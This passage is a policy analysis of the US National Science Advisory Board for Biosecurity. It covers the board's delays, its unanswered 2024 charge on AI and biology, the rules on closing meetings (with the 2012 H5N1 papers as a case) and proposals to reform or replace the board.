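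Some companies did not wait for officials to act. In March 2006 Relman showed the board a *New Scientist* survey of twelve DNA companies, in which five said they screened orders for sequences useful to bioterrorists. By October 2010 most suppliers were screening all orders for double-stranded DNA, the usual form, according to the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The board's report may have encouraged them, or they may have worried about their reputations. Either way, companies can act on good public advice before officials do, and so could an AI developer.

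Scientists resisted new paperwork under the board's 2007 oversight framework, and the government did not act on most of its recommendations for almost five years. The government issued a policy for federal agencies on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. A companion policy for universities and other research institutions, which were central to the board's proposal, took effect only in 2015.

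Officials moved faster on gain-of-function research, perhaps because they had paused funding for some of it until they had a policy. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Scientists with suspended grants had reason to press for an answer. The pause also made delay safer because most of the worrying experiments were on hold, but no similar restriction applies to AI models while a committee considers them.

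The board's March 2023 advice became a policy 14 months later, but the policy was not due to take effect until 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, by early September 2025. The board had no part in the delay that followed. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the release date as 28 July, almost eleven months late.

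Delay in asking the board is harder to measure, because people can disagree about when officials should have seen a problem, but the H5N1 case is fairly clear. In 2006 an NIH panel called for experiments on how bird flu might start to spread between people, and NIH soon commissioned and funded several. Nobody consulted the board until the results were ready for publication, about five years later. The board then answered in 40 days. Relman complained that it should not have to discuss such issues at "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

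After the board's March 2012 vote, officials took 31 months to ask for its advice on gain-of-function research in general. They took 22 months to ask about AI after the January 2023 meeting, where the board's draft advice called for continued assessment of computational methods. The government often took longer to ask than the board took to answer, though the AI charge is becoming an exception. By September 2026, the board had gone 21 months without answering it, longer than any of the four policy reviews had taken.

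### How far would AI have moved?

If the board had answered the AI charge at its average speed, its report would have appeared in January 2026. The members could have considered Evo 2, which Arc Institute released in February 2025, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The report would have come too early to cover OpenAI's February 2026 account of GPT-5 running experiments in a robotic laboratory, or the advances that SecureBio measured in April and June. If officials had then taken their average time to act, the policy would have arrived in the second half of 2028.

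Counting new models somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many are small improvements that would not change sensible advice. How soon a conclusion about danger becomes unreliable matters more. Anthropic was less confident in its June 2026 assessment than in its April one that its models fell short of its biological weapons threshold. A board that began a 13-month study in April would have seen its main question change in the second month.

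Biological design tools are harder to track than chatbots, because university groups can release them with less publicity. The 2024 charge treated design tools and general models as separate subjects, but by late November 2026 OpenAI's general GPT-6 models were designing proteins themselves, with some help from specialised models, so a report with separate rules for chatbots and design tools would already need revision.

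The board's 2011 review took 40 days, less than the time between Anthropic's two assessments, so that pace would be fast enough for a single model. But the review involved 22 voting members, helped by about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Several companies release leading models, and reviewing each model this way would be close to a full-time job, while the board now has five voting members, all part-time.

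### Do principles need to be quick?

Biosecurity offers good evidence that an adviser on principles doesn't have to keep up with every release. In 2004 the National Academies panel under Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny. They included work that made a vaccine ineffective, made a pathogen more virulent or transmissible, or changed the hosts it could infect, all of which are among the seven outcomes in the U.S. Government policy of July 2026. Genetic engineering changed enormously in those 22 years, but people still fear much the same results.

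The more specific parts of the old rules did not last as well. Earlier policy on dual-use research applied those categories to 15 named pathogens and toxins, but the 2026 policy replaces the list with a general assessment of risk. Similarly, the 2009 draft guidance recommended screening DNA orders of at least 200 base pairs, the letter pairs that make up DNA. Within a year officials had agreed that the limit had no scientific justification and removed it. They kept the basic method of checking the customer and the sequence, then following up anything suspicious.

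The board could take the same approach to AI and give advice that doesn't depend on which company currently has the best model. It might say that developers should test whether a model helps people make a pathogen more transmissible, and leave the choice of test to a body that can update it every few months. It could also recommend that developers test a model before releasing its weights.

Some principles go out of date because they rest on an estimate of what the technology can do. In January 2023, the board's draft advice was to leave computational work out of dual-use review for the time being. Less than two years later, officials asked the board to reconsider. The July 2026 policy has the same weakness, since it leaves most purely computational research unrestricted and requires a review only every four years. Four years may be a reasonable interval for reviewing a list of dangerous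 outcomes, but it is far too long for reviewing a judgement about whether software can help bring them about.

In October 2010, six months after the board's report on synthetic biology, Relman returned to the board with a presentation on new advances in the field, including a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesised genome. This let the members consider whether their advice still held without starting another study. Such a check takes only part of a meeting, but it does require the board to meet.

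Several of the seven areas in the AI charge would suit a board that takes about a year to give advice. Criteria for publication, education for scientists, proportionate safeguards and the case for structured access rest largely on principles that should last. Advice about model evaluations and safeguards on deployed systems depends instead on what current models can do and how people get round their controls. The board would have to revisit those subjects several times a year, but it has met at least three times in only four of the years since 2005.

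## Can a board bound to meet in public discuss dangerous biological information?

The board can discuss dangerous biological information in private if the health secretary, or an official acting for him, agrees in writing that one of ten legal grounds applies. Classified intelligence and company secrets usually fit one of these grounds. Dangerous but unclassified science is harder to fit, and it makes up much of the worrying information in AI-enabled biology. Closing a meeting doesn't guarantee that its papers stay confidential, because the law deals with meetings and papers separately.

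### What the law makes public

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) rules in the eCFR, the agency must publish a notice of a committee meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven days ahead. The notice gives the meeting's time, place and purpose, a summary of the agenda and instructions for sending comments.

The board's meetings are open by default. The *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) section of the United States Code lets interested people attend, address the committee or file written statements, subject to reasonable rules. The agency's guidelines determine whether members of the public may speak.

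The act also lets anyone inspect the drafts, working papers, studies and other documents that the committee wrote or received, unless the Freedom of Information Act exempts them. The wording covers anything "made available to" the committee, so a document probably counts even if staff show it to the members and then take it back. The minutes must record who attended and what the members discussed and concluded, and must include copies of every report they received. The chair should certify the minutes within 90 days.

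The membership must also be fairly balanced. Under the rules, agencies are to consider whom the advice might affect, look widely for candidates and include people with relevant technical experience. For advice on AI models, an agency might look for biologists who use the models, people who build them and health officials who would respond to an outbreak. Balance is especially important in a closed meeting, because the public can't attend and offer views that the members lack.

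All this makes the board a poor place to report a newly discovered danger. On its *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) Meeting* (2024) page, NIH told commenters for the November 2024 meeting on AI to leave out "proprietary, classified, confidential, or sensitive information" because it might post their comments. A researcher who had found a way to get dangerous virus designs out of a public model would have had to report it elsewhere.

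### Who can close a meeting, and why

To close all or part of a meeting, the designated federal officer sends the head of the agency a request citing a specific legal ground. If the agency head agrees, an official issues a written decision, which the public can ask to see. The meeting notice also states the legal ground for the closure.

Congress lets the President or the agency head, rather than the board's members, decide whether to close a meeting. The grounds for closing one come from a 1976 law on open meetings at agencies run by several people jointly, such as regulatory commissions. In those agencies, a majority of the members must vote to close a meeting, according to EPIC's *Text of the Government in the Sunshine Act*, a copy of the law from a privacy group. Congress applied the same grounds to advisory committees that year, according to ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a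 federal guide to the act of that name.

Closing a meeting suspends only the duties to let the public attend and take part. The agency must still give notice, keep minutes and follow the rules on documents. The committee must also publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

Four of the ten grounds could cover discussions of AI and biology:

- Classified information. An executive order must authorise secrecy in the interests of defence or foreign policy, and officials must in fact have classified the information properly.
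- Information that another statute protects. That statute must either leave officials no choice about withholding the information or set particular criteria for doing so.
- Trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that somebody has supplied and that is privileged or confidential.
- Information whose premature release would probably "significantly frustrate" something the agency proposes to do. Officials cannot use this ground once they have told the public what they propose.

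Officials could also close a session to protect personal privacy or law-enforcement records, or because a speaker might accuse someone of a crime. These grounds might apply if the board discussed a scientist whose use of a chatbot looked suspicious. The other three grounds, which cover personnel rules, bank supervision and legal proceedings, would rarely be relevant.

Federal advisory committees often meet in closed session. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, met in private for two days in February 2012, according to *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2012). *Meeting of the National Biodefense Science Board* (2012) announced that the health department's biodefence board planned a closed teleconference the following week, on the ground that an open meeting would release information prematurely. The Federal Register (2024) notice of the biosecurity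 board's public meeting on AI is directly followed by a notice closing a meeting of NIH's infectious-disease institute to protect trade secrets and personal privacy.

### Dangerous but unclassified

A public meeting can reveal dangerous information in several ways. A member might read out a detail, such as the mutations that let a virus infect a new host. Someone might reveal only an idea, such as that a certain kind of training data restores an ability that a model's developers removed. The choice of topic alone can reveal too much, because a federal board that spends an afternoon on one obscure toxin shows everyone that experts fear it.

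None of the ten grounds mentions danger to the public. The classified-information ground comes closest, but officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That usually excludes a foreign laboratory's manuscript or the output of a company's model. Classification is also of little use once the information is online.

The ground for closing a meeting to discuss information protected by another statute has a similar gap. The law on select agents, for example, protects laboratories' registration records and security arrangements, but it doesn't make a method of altering a virus confidential. A university virologist's method is not obviously a trade secret or commercial information either.

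The premature-release ground is more promising when officials face a particular decision. If they are considering asking a journal to leave out a method, discussing that method in public would defeat the purpose of the request. The ground is much harder to use when the board only wants to understand what the latest models can do and no agency has proposed any action.

Even if one of these grounds allows the board to close a meeting, officials need a separate exemption to withhold the papers. The Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for classified information, information that other statutes protect and confidential business information, but none worded like the premature-release ground. Officials might therefore be able to close a discussion of a dangerous manuscript to the public and still have trouble refusing a request for the manuscript.

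The board has tried to define the kind of research that scientists should not publish in the usual way. A draft report from NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) sets out four attributes:

1. The research produces a strain that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or has some comparable property, and could do substantial harm to populations of mammals or other animals.
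2. The harm could occur in the near term.
3. Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing, limited or vulnerable.
4. Someone could misuse the results with little or no further information, and with readily accessible skills, technology and materials.

The members left open whether a study must have all four, and thought one could sometimes be decisive. They also listed milder options than suppression, such as delaying publication until a countermeasure is available.

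The definition is useful for AI, though the fourth attribute is now harder to judge. In 2012 the members could ask what a competent laboratory could do with a paper, but today they would also have to ask what a less competent one could do with help from a chatbot that explains the missing steps. The answer could change with each new model, so a paper that was safe to publish in 2012 might not be safe to publish in 2026.

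### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 papers are the board's best-documented attempt to handle hazardous but unclassified information. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread between humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets.

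The government was fairly open about why the board first wanted the journals to leave out the methods and data. In January NIH (2012) said that the details might help people "who might wish to do harm". *Science* published the board's own explanation on 31 January, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013).

The plan depended on a system for giving the details cut from the papers to scientists who needed them. The journals would consider the cuts only if such a system existed, and by March officials had not found one. Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international mechanism and that "no agency was willing to take it on", according to *One Study, Two Paths*.

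At the closed meeting in March 2012, members read both revised papers, questioned the authors, and saw unpublished data on how the virus was behaving in nature. National security officials gave them a classified briefing. Journal editors and foreign public-health experts also took part in the meeting.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), which the board published afterwards, gives the reasons on both sides of the divided vote on Fouchier's paper. The majority concluded the data were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought the data were "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that disease surveillance could make much use of the mutations soon. Both groups agreed the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive research with selected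 people.

This recorded the private argument well, because it showed the public exactly what the members disagreed about without revealing any of the mutations. But readers could not judge who was right until the journals published the papers, and by then it was too late to withhold them.

The secrecy drew criticism from abroad. At the end of a February meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board came to worry that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed to prepare for an outbreak. NIH's Amy Patterson made the same point about the regions most at risk from the virus.

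The decision to publish drew criticism from inside the board. According to Maher, Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote to Patterson that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He complained that senior influenza experts were missing and that no disinterested specialist had assessed how easily someone with limited skills could repeat the work. He called the classified briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard.

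Patterson rejected this point by point, according to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) in CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directs. She wrote that NIH had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had no record of comments or suggested experts from Osterholm. She added that several members had told her the briefing was "thorough and helpful", but that she was not allowed to discuss its contents.

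Outsiders still cannot settle the dispute over the briefing. Osterholm's charge that the speakers were one-sided may have been unfair, but NIH had funded both studies, and its staff planned the agenda for a closed meeting. In an open session, reporters and rival virologists could have judged the speakers for themselves.

The case also suggests that the number of experts who see the evidence matters more than whether the public sees it. Some of the new data that helped change the members' minds had been revealed at the Geneva meeting but were not public either.

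### A company's test results

Suppose an AI company has finished testing a new model's biological abilities a month before release. The board is preparing advice on model evaluations and asks for the full file on those tests. Different parts of the file would need different legal protection.

| Part of the file | Most likely ground for a closed session | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on well-known tests | Confidential commercial information | The ground no longer applies once the company publishes the scores |
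| Unpublished test questions | Trade secret or commercial information | A non-profit tester may have no commercial interest in them |
| Answers that contain workable laboratory methods | Commercial information, arguably | They are sensitive because of the biology, not their commercial value |
| Ways that testers got round the safety filters | Trade secret or commercial information | The public may have good reason to know that the filters are weak |
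| Launch date and customer numbers | Commercial information | Little |
| Records of a user who tried something suspicious | Personal privacy or law-enforcement records | The law-enforcement ground covers only investigatory records |

The model's dangerous answers are the hardest material to justify discussing in a closed session. Before the launch, the company could argue that everything the model produces is commercially confidential because competitors could learn from it, and that might well be enough to close the session. The argument is weaker after the launch, when customers can put similar questions to the model. It would not apply to an identical answer from a model that a university had already released for free. The law might therefore allow a closed session on a dangerous answer from a company's model but not on the same answer from a university's.

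Officials would also have discretion over whether to close the meeting. The grounds allow them to close it but do not require it, and do not apply if the agency finds that the public interest requires an open meeting. The company might supply the file on the understanding that the session would be private, then find that officials wanted to discuss its weak filters in public. This discretion is a useful safeguard for the public, since a company can call a result confidential mainly because it is embarrassing.

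The company might not share the file. No general law requires it to, and the board has nothing to offer in return. Companies give outsiders sensitive access when they see a benefit, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, but a federal board's minutes would be public and people could request its papers. A company that already has a testing agreement with CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would have little reason to give the same file to a second group of officials under looser rules.

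The company would be more likely to offer a summary or a spoken briefing. A briefing leaves no company document for someone to request, although the minutes must describe the discussion accurately. The members could learn how the company ran its tests and what it concluded, but they would struggle to find mistakes because the company would have chosen what to tell them.

### Ways to keep the details private

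The board's simplest option is to have a working group read the sensitive material. The open-meeting rules generally don't apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee. A few members could study an AI model's answers in private and tell the full board, for instance, that the model gave correct advice on seven of ten laboratory steps, including two that people usually learn only by practice. The board could then discuss in public whether a model with that ability needs stronger safeguards.

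This works as long as the summary contains enough for the board to make a decision. If two members of the working group disagree about whether the seven answers were correct, the rest of the board has to see the answers or decide whom to trust. The board cannot avoid this by approving the group's advice without discussion, because the open-meeting rules would then apply to the group's own meetings.

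Members with security clearances can also hear classified evidence, as they did in 2012. This is essential for intelligence about who might want to make a weapon, but less suitable for AI evaluations, most of which companies and universities carry out without classifying anything. Clearances take time and normally require US citizenship, so requiring them would exclude some of the machine-learning specialists the board lacks. Members who hear classified evidence also cannot fully explain their reasoning afterwards.

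A report with a restricted annex would let the board publish its recommendations and send the dangerous details only to officials. The main weakness is that an annex is a committee document, which officials can withhold only under a freedom-of-information exemption. They could probably protect classified or commercial material, but an unclassified method from a university would be vulnerable to disclosure. An annex should still be easier to manage than the plan for the H5N1 papers, which required officials to identify influenza researchers around the world and supply them with the details. An annex might have a few dozen readers in Washington.

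Congress could remove the legal doubt. It has let some bodies operate outside the act, including committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt that office's committees when national security requires it, and the National Academies follow separate rules. A complete exemption for the board would be quick to draft, but it would also remove the public's right to notice of meetings, minutes and papers on subjects that are not dangerous.

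A narrower statute would do less damage. Congress could define a class of biological information that officials must withhold, perhaps based on the board's four attributes from 2012. The board could then close meetings under the existing exemption for information that another statute protects, and a matching exemption in the Freedom of Information Act could cover its papers. The definition would be hard to draft, because a loose one would let agencies hide ordinary mistakes and a precise one might draw attention to the most dangerous methods.

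The members could discuss much of the 2024 AI charge in public, including the parts that rest on general principles, such as education for scientists. They would need privacy mainly for test answers, weaknesses in safeguards that companies are still using, and worked examples of what a harmful dataset contains. A working group could discuss most of these topics in private under the present rules.

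### The case for openness

One stated purpose of the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* is to keep the public informed about committees' membership, activities and cost. Another reason for this board to meet in public is that NIH both runs it and funds much of the research it advises on, and an audience can notice if the agency invites only speakers who agree with it.

Secrecy in this field has already caused complaints, including from the board. In preliminary recommendations in January 2023, the board criticised wide gaps in the oversight of research on enhanced pathogens, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The words "vague and secretive" come from the group's headline. Still, the board could make the criticism publicly because its draft was a public document.

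The most detailed recent argument comes from *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report used agency documents, interviews with officials and data from 2017 to 2024 to examine how the health department reviews the risks of pathogen research. It found that the department already published some review results. For example, the department's preparedness agency described four projects on enhanced pathogens that had gone through a special review. The researchers modified three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth.

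In December 2024 the department's agencies sent the White House a report on risks and safeguards in their dual-use research, but did not make the same information public. NIH told the auditors that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins covered by the dual-use policies. The Food and Drug Administration said it did not publish such details because nobody required it to.

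GAO recommended that the department regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would ensure transparency about the scope of such research and the measures to reduce risk once the new federal policy was ready. GAO had reason to be sceptical, because the department had not carried out, as of December 2025, a 2023 recommendation to say more about who reviews enhanced-pathogen research and how.

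Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supported publishing general information but warned about security risks and proprietary details. Their argument can be extended, because facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A hostile reader could use a list of rejected experiments, with the reasons for rejection, to learn which ideas experts consider most likely to work. Officials also cannot undo publication, but they can release a withheld paper later.

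These are good reasons to withhold methods, but GAO asked for totals, outcomes and safeguards, and it accepted that officials should take security into account. NIH already expects similar disclosure from the institutions it funds for recombinant-DNA research. Since June 2025, they have been expected to post the minutes of their local biosafety committees, which record the reasons for decisions.

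For AI models, the board could publish how many it had examined, what kind of tests it relied on, how the members voted and why they disagreed. Deciding when to publish the details of a weakness would be harder. If the members learned that a certain form of question got past a chatbot's filters, they could keep it private until the company fixed the problem and then publish an account of it. If the model's weights were already public, nobody could fix every copy, and the details might have to stay private for as long as people could use the model.

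## What would make the existing board fit for the task?

Without Congress, the health secretary could give the board most of the expertise it lacks by filling its twenty empty seats, and could restart its AI work with a new charge. Only Congress could let the members take up a subject without waiting for a request. Hardly anyone has publicly proposed that, and most people who want change in this field want a new agency instead.

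### Who has proposed reform?

The clearest proposal to change the board came two months after it received the AI charge. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) called for a federal agency that would regulate risky biology regardless of who pays for it. The paper's five writers included Gerald Parker, who chaired the board when it received the charge. Their proposal would move the board from NIH into the new agency, which would consult the board on regulations and standards and keep its charter up to date.

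Even this plan does not specifically assign AI to the board. The agency's own staff would watch for misuse of AI, in consultation with the White House science office and the departments of homeland security, energy and commerce. The passage on advisory boards does not cover which experts the board needs or whether it could choose its own subjects.

When Parker testified to Congress in October 2023, he was still chairing the board but spoke only for himself, and none of his five recommendations would have changed the board. In *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards*, Parker (2023) asked for an independent study of how to separate safety oversight from the agencies that fund research. He called an independent authority "overdue" but warned about the bureaucracy that new organisations bring.

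Another former member, Michael Osterholm, was blunter about how officials ran the board. He learned in July 2014 that he was losing his seat, and told a reporter he had given up trying to predict what the board would do, according to Vence. A fixed timetable might have addressed that complaint. Members of the public who wrote to the board had other priorities. One submission in NIH's *Written Public Comments to the NSABB* (2023) asked for binding law on risky pathogen research and hoped the board would recommend it.

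Members of Congress have mostly proposed giving this work to other bodies. The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* would have the health department's preparedness chief assess the risks, and the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a separate board. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, and would give the White House science office 90 days to review federal biosecurity programmes and plan improvements. The bill does not mention the existing board, although a full review would presumably include it. Nor does the Congressional Research Service's November 2026 survey of AI and biosecurity policy, which describes several other bills.

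Outside government, NTI (2025) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) both argue for a new national agency. These groups worry mainly about gaps in oversight and enforcement, which no advisory board could close. That probably explains why so few people have written about repairing the existing board.

### What the secretary could do alone

The secretary would first have to make sure the board has a valid charter. After that, appointments would help most. Twenty seats are enough for several people who have tested AI models, as well as the virologist, ethicist and intelligence specialist the board lacks.

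The health department knows how to run such a search. On 22 October 2026 it opened applications for another of its committees, the National Biodefense Science Board, with a deadline one month later. The department's preparedness office, ASPR, tells applicants to expect a three-year commitment and no pay. The biosecurity board's budget includes compensation for members, but this could hardly match an AI company's salary.

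New members would cure the lack of expertise and nothing else, since officials would still control their meetings and their seats.

Besides dropping the references to the 2024 policy, a new charge could remove part of the delay by giving the board a standing question. For example, the secretary could ask for a short report every six months on which kinds of model need biological testing before release, and an earlier one if the evidence changed. The board would then not have to wait for officials to raise the subject, as it did with AI, but a later secretary could withdraw the charge or schedule no meetings.

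Officials can easily do without the board, as NIH recently showed. In September 2025 it began to replace its main biosafety guidelines, which are close to the centre of the board's legal remit, and it published a draft policy the following August. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft drew on six regional listening sessions, smaller meetings around the country and an online portal. These probably reached far more people than a board meeting would have. But the board held no meeting while NIH was preparing the draft, and the law did not require one.

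### What a new charter could add

The secretary also approves the charter, so amending it is not much harder than sending the board a charge. The main difference is that the charter is a public document that staff file with Congress, and it stays in force for up to two years unless replaced.

Adding AI evaluation to the charter's list of suggested fields would prompt officials to look for people with that expertise, but would not oblige them to appoint any. More staff would make a bigger difference. At the rate in the 2024 charter on NIH's page, one full-time employee would cost about $218,000 and three about $650,000. Three people could follow new models, summarise the technical evidence and arrange for outside laboratories to run tests, although the tests would cost extra.

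A standing subcommittee on AI would be the most useful addition. NIH's designated officer can already create one, but it would be harder to drop quietly if the charter required it. Its quorum would be only three members, who could read sensitive material in private. The subcommittee might meet every month, compare the latest test results with earlier ones, and send the full board a finding of a page or two. The board could then vote at an online meeting on seven days' notice, which is fast enough to keep up with new models, provided the officer calls the meeting.

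A charter requirement is a poor way to make the board meet more often. In 2014 the charter called for two meetings a year, according to Pandora Report, but the board had not met for twenty months, and people outside the department could do little about it.

### What only Congress could change

The statute contains no meeting schedule, gives the members no power to convene themselves, and does not require anyone to answer their reports. Congress could change all of this, but each change has limits:

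| Change to the law | What it would cure | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the core duty to life-sciences research and relevant AI models, whoever pays | Doubt about whether the board may study company models | Officials still could not make a company follow the advice |
| Let a majority of members call a meeting and choose its subject | Dependence on requests | Members could lose their seats for raising an unwelcome subject |
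| Fix a minimum number of meetings a year | Long silences | Officials could fill the agendas with other matters |
| Require a public reply to each report by a deadline | Uncertainty about what officials will do | The reply could be a refusal |
| Move the board out of NIH | Control by an agency that funds the research | A new host could neglect the board as well |
| Protect hazardous methods and company files from disclosure | Some of the reluctance to share them | Companies could still decline |

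The fifth change would need an act of Congress because the U.S. Code requires the secretary to establish the board "acting through the Director of NIH". A secretary could perhaps lend the board staff from another office, but probably could not move it to a different agency. Moving the board to a new agency, as Snyder and colleagues propose, would therefore require a change in the law even if that agency already existed.

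Letting members call a meeting would depart from the usual rule that a federal official decides when meetings happen. Congress could keep some of that safeguard by requiring the designated officer to convene the board within 30 days of a majority's request, and to attend as usual. A member who worked for an AI company could still press for a meeting on a topic that suited the company, but on a full board would need a dozen colleagues to agree.

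Congress could give the health secretary 90 days to answer the board's advice. It often sets such deadlines. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill, for example, would require the science office to report to Congress within 90 days of finishing its review, and the commerce department to update its DNA screening rules at least every two years. A quick reply would not guarantee quicker action, but it would show others which advice the government had rejected and why. Congress could also have the board's reports sent to congressional committees, as happens with the National Biodefense Science Board, so that someone outside the health department would read the advice.

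The board's disclosure rules could borrow wording from two proposals. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would apply the freedom-of-information exemption for confidential business records to customer information that DNA companies submit. Snyder and colleagues would go further and exempt anything their proposed agency withheld for reasons of security, laboratory safety, business confidentiality or privacy. The bill's narrower exemption would suit a company's test file better than a dangerous method from a university.

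Extending the board's duty to private work would only let its members study and discuss what companies do. That is less drastic than extending oversight beyond federally funded research, which would give officials power over companies. Parker told Congress that extending oversight in this way would take legislation. Congress last rewrote the board's duties in December 2022, so a further amendment is quite possible. But the Cotton–Klobuchar bill contains none of these changes, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

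### Reform or replacement?

Reforming the board could start sooner than setting up a new agency, because the board already exists in law and a secretary could appoint members while Congress was still arguing about the agency. The board also has links to government that a new body would have to build. Eight departments and offices have guaranteed non-voting seats, and advice about a biological model may affect several of them. The officials who would have to carry out that advice could point out problems before the board voted.

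The board also has some standing with life scientists, who build many of the biological design tools. When it was considering pathogen policy, more than thirty leaders in science, medicine and public health sent it joint recommendations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Joins Over 30 Biosecurity Leaders Supporting Proposed Recommendations*. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that the board's advice was one of the sources of a US oversight system that is "arguably" the most rigorous in the world. Both examples concern pathogens and date from when the board was active. There is little sign that AI developers would take the board as seriously.

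The case against reforming the board is that its main weakness is its place in government. The Federation of American Scientists argues that federal biosecurity runs on a "whoops then fix" cycle, in which officials wait for something to go wrong and then give the problem to whichever agency is handy. On this view, each agency notices only the dangers its existing tools can address, and piecemeal repairs create an "illusion of progress". The group cites the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose eleven members, including four serving members of Congress, unanimously called for a single dedicated capability in 2025. A former adviser to the commission similarly writes in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that biosafety and biosecurity oversight has no "natural home" in government.

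The board's history fits the cycle fairly well. It was created after the anthrax letters and revived in 2014 after a run of laboratory accidents. The AI charge is an exception, because officials issued it before any known attack or outbreak involving AI. They also asked about customer checks and controls on deployed models, which are well outside NIH's usual tools. So officials can put a broad and timely question to a board inside NIH, though this one got no answer.

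Snyder and colleagues object to agencies overseeing research that they fund, because of the real or apparent conflict of interest. That objection applies to a genome model built with an NIH grant or a dataset that NIH hosts, but much less to a commercial chatbot. The more likely problem with chatbots is that NIH would neglect their safety, since it is not the agency's main business.

Critics are right that the board has to wait for officials before and after it does its work, and more staff would not change that. On synthetic DNA, officials took more than three times as long to act as the board had taken to report. In 2011, its part-time members gave their first advice on the bird flu papers within weeks. The Federation of American Scientists imagines that a dedicated agency would have introduced DNA screening within 18 months, instead of the two decades it has taken to get even basic oversight.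 That thought experiment is optimistic, and it is not evidence that the board itself is slow.

The changes that a secretary can make alone are therefore limited, because they depend on the same official whose department left the AI charge unanswered. Under the present rules, a secretary who wanted the advice could get much of it, but a secretary could also let a well-staffed board become inactive again.

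Reform and replacement are also partly compatible, because the proposed agencies would mainly take over regulation and oversight and would still need outside advice. Snyder and colleagues, who want a new agency, would keep the board for that purpose. But their agency would house the board and revise its charter, so the board would advise on rules written by the agency that houses it. The members would also still have to wait for a request, now from the new agency, unless Congress gave them some control over their meetings.

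## Would an independent successor do better?

An independent successor could have money, staff and the freedom to choose its own cases, all of which the present board lacks. But the two designs closest to being set up would judge grant proposals, and neither would advise on AI. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a board with a veto over risky federal grants. The July 2026 federal policy calls for a panel to review much the same grants. Several groups have proposed a single agency for biosafety and biosecurity, which could deal with AI companies if Congress gave it broad enough powers.

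### The Life Sciences Research Security Board

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the bill in March 2025 with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. Paul had introduced a version alone in the previous Congress. Representative Morgan Griffith of Virginia has posted a similar text on his House website. The Senate's homeland security committee, which Paul chairs, sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment on 17 September 2025. It then needed to pass both chambers, and it will lapse in January 2027 if it does not.

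The text Congress published that September would create an independent agency with nine members and up to 25 other staff. It would authorise $30 million a year until 2035, more than 150 times the estimated annual cost of the present board. A full-time executive director, confirmed by the Senate, would chair the agency. The other members would be five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. All nine would come from outside government and receive security clearances.

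The review would work like this:

1. An institution that applies for federal life-sciences money states, under penalty of perjury, whether the work is high-risk.
2. The funding agency checks the statement. It notifies the board of every life-sciences award it plans to make, at least 30 days ahead.
3. If the work is high-risk, the agency cannot pay for it until the board approves. The board decides by majority vote within 120 days.
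4. The board also sets the minimum laboratory containment, security measures and staff checks for the project.
5. If a project becomes high-risk after it has started, the researchers pause it within 24 hours and notify the agency within five days.

The board could also examine a proposal that nobody had flagged, suspend grants that were already running, and order agencies to hand over classified records. It would make the final decision on what the bill's definitions mean. The present board has none of these powers and cannot call its own meetings.

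High-risk research means experiments that might make a "high-consequence pathogen" more transmissible or more virulent, and other dual-use research of concern involving such a pathogen. The bill lists many of these pathogens, including Ebola, Nipah, the plague bacterium and most influenza A viruses. The definition also covers any other pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease, and the board could add more by majority vote.

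### Could that board examine AI models?

The bill does not mention AI, but it might cover some models. It defines life-sciences research to include bioinformatics, and its dual-use category includes work that yields knowledge or technology that someone could misuse with little or no modification. For example, a university might seek a federal grant to train a model that predicts which mutations would help Nipah virus escape a vaccine. The board could reasonably treat that as high-risk research, although the July 2026 policy leaves such modelling unrestricted.

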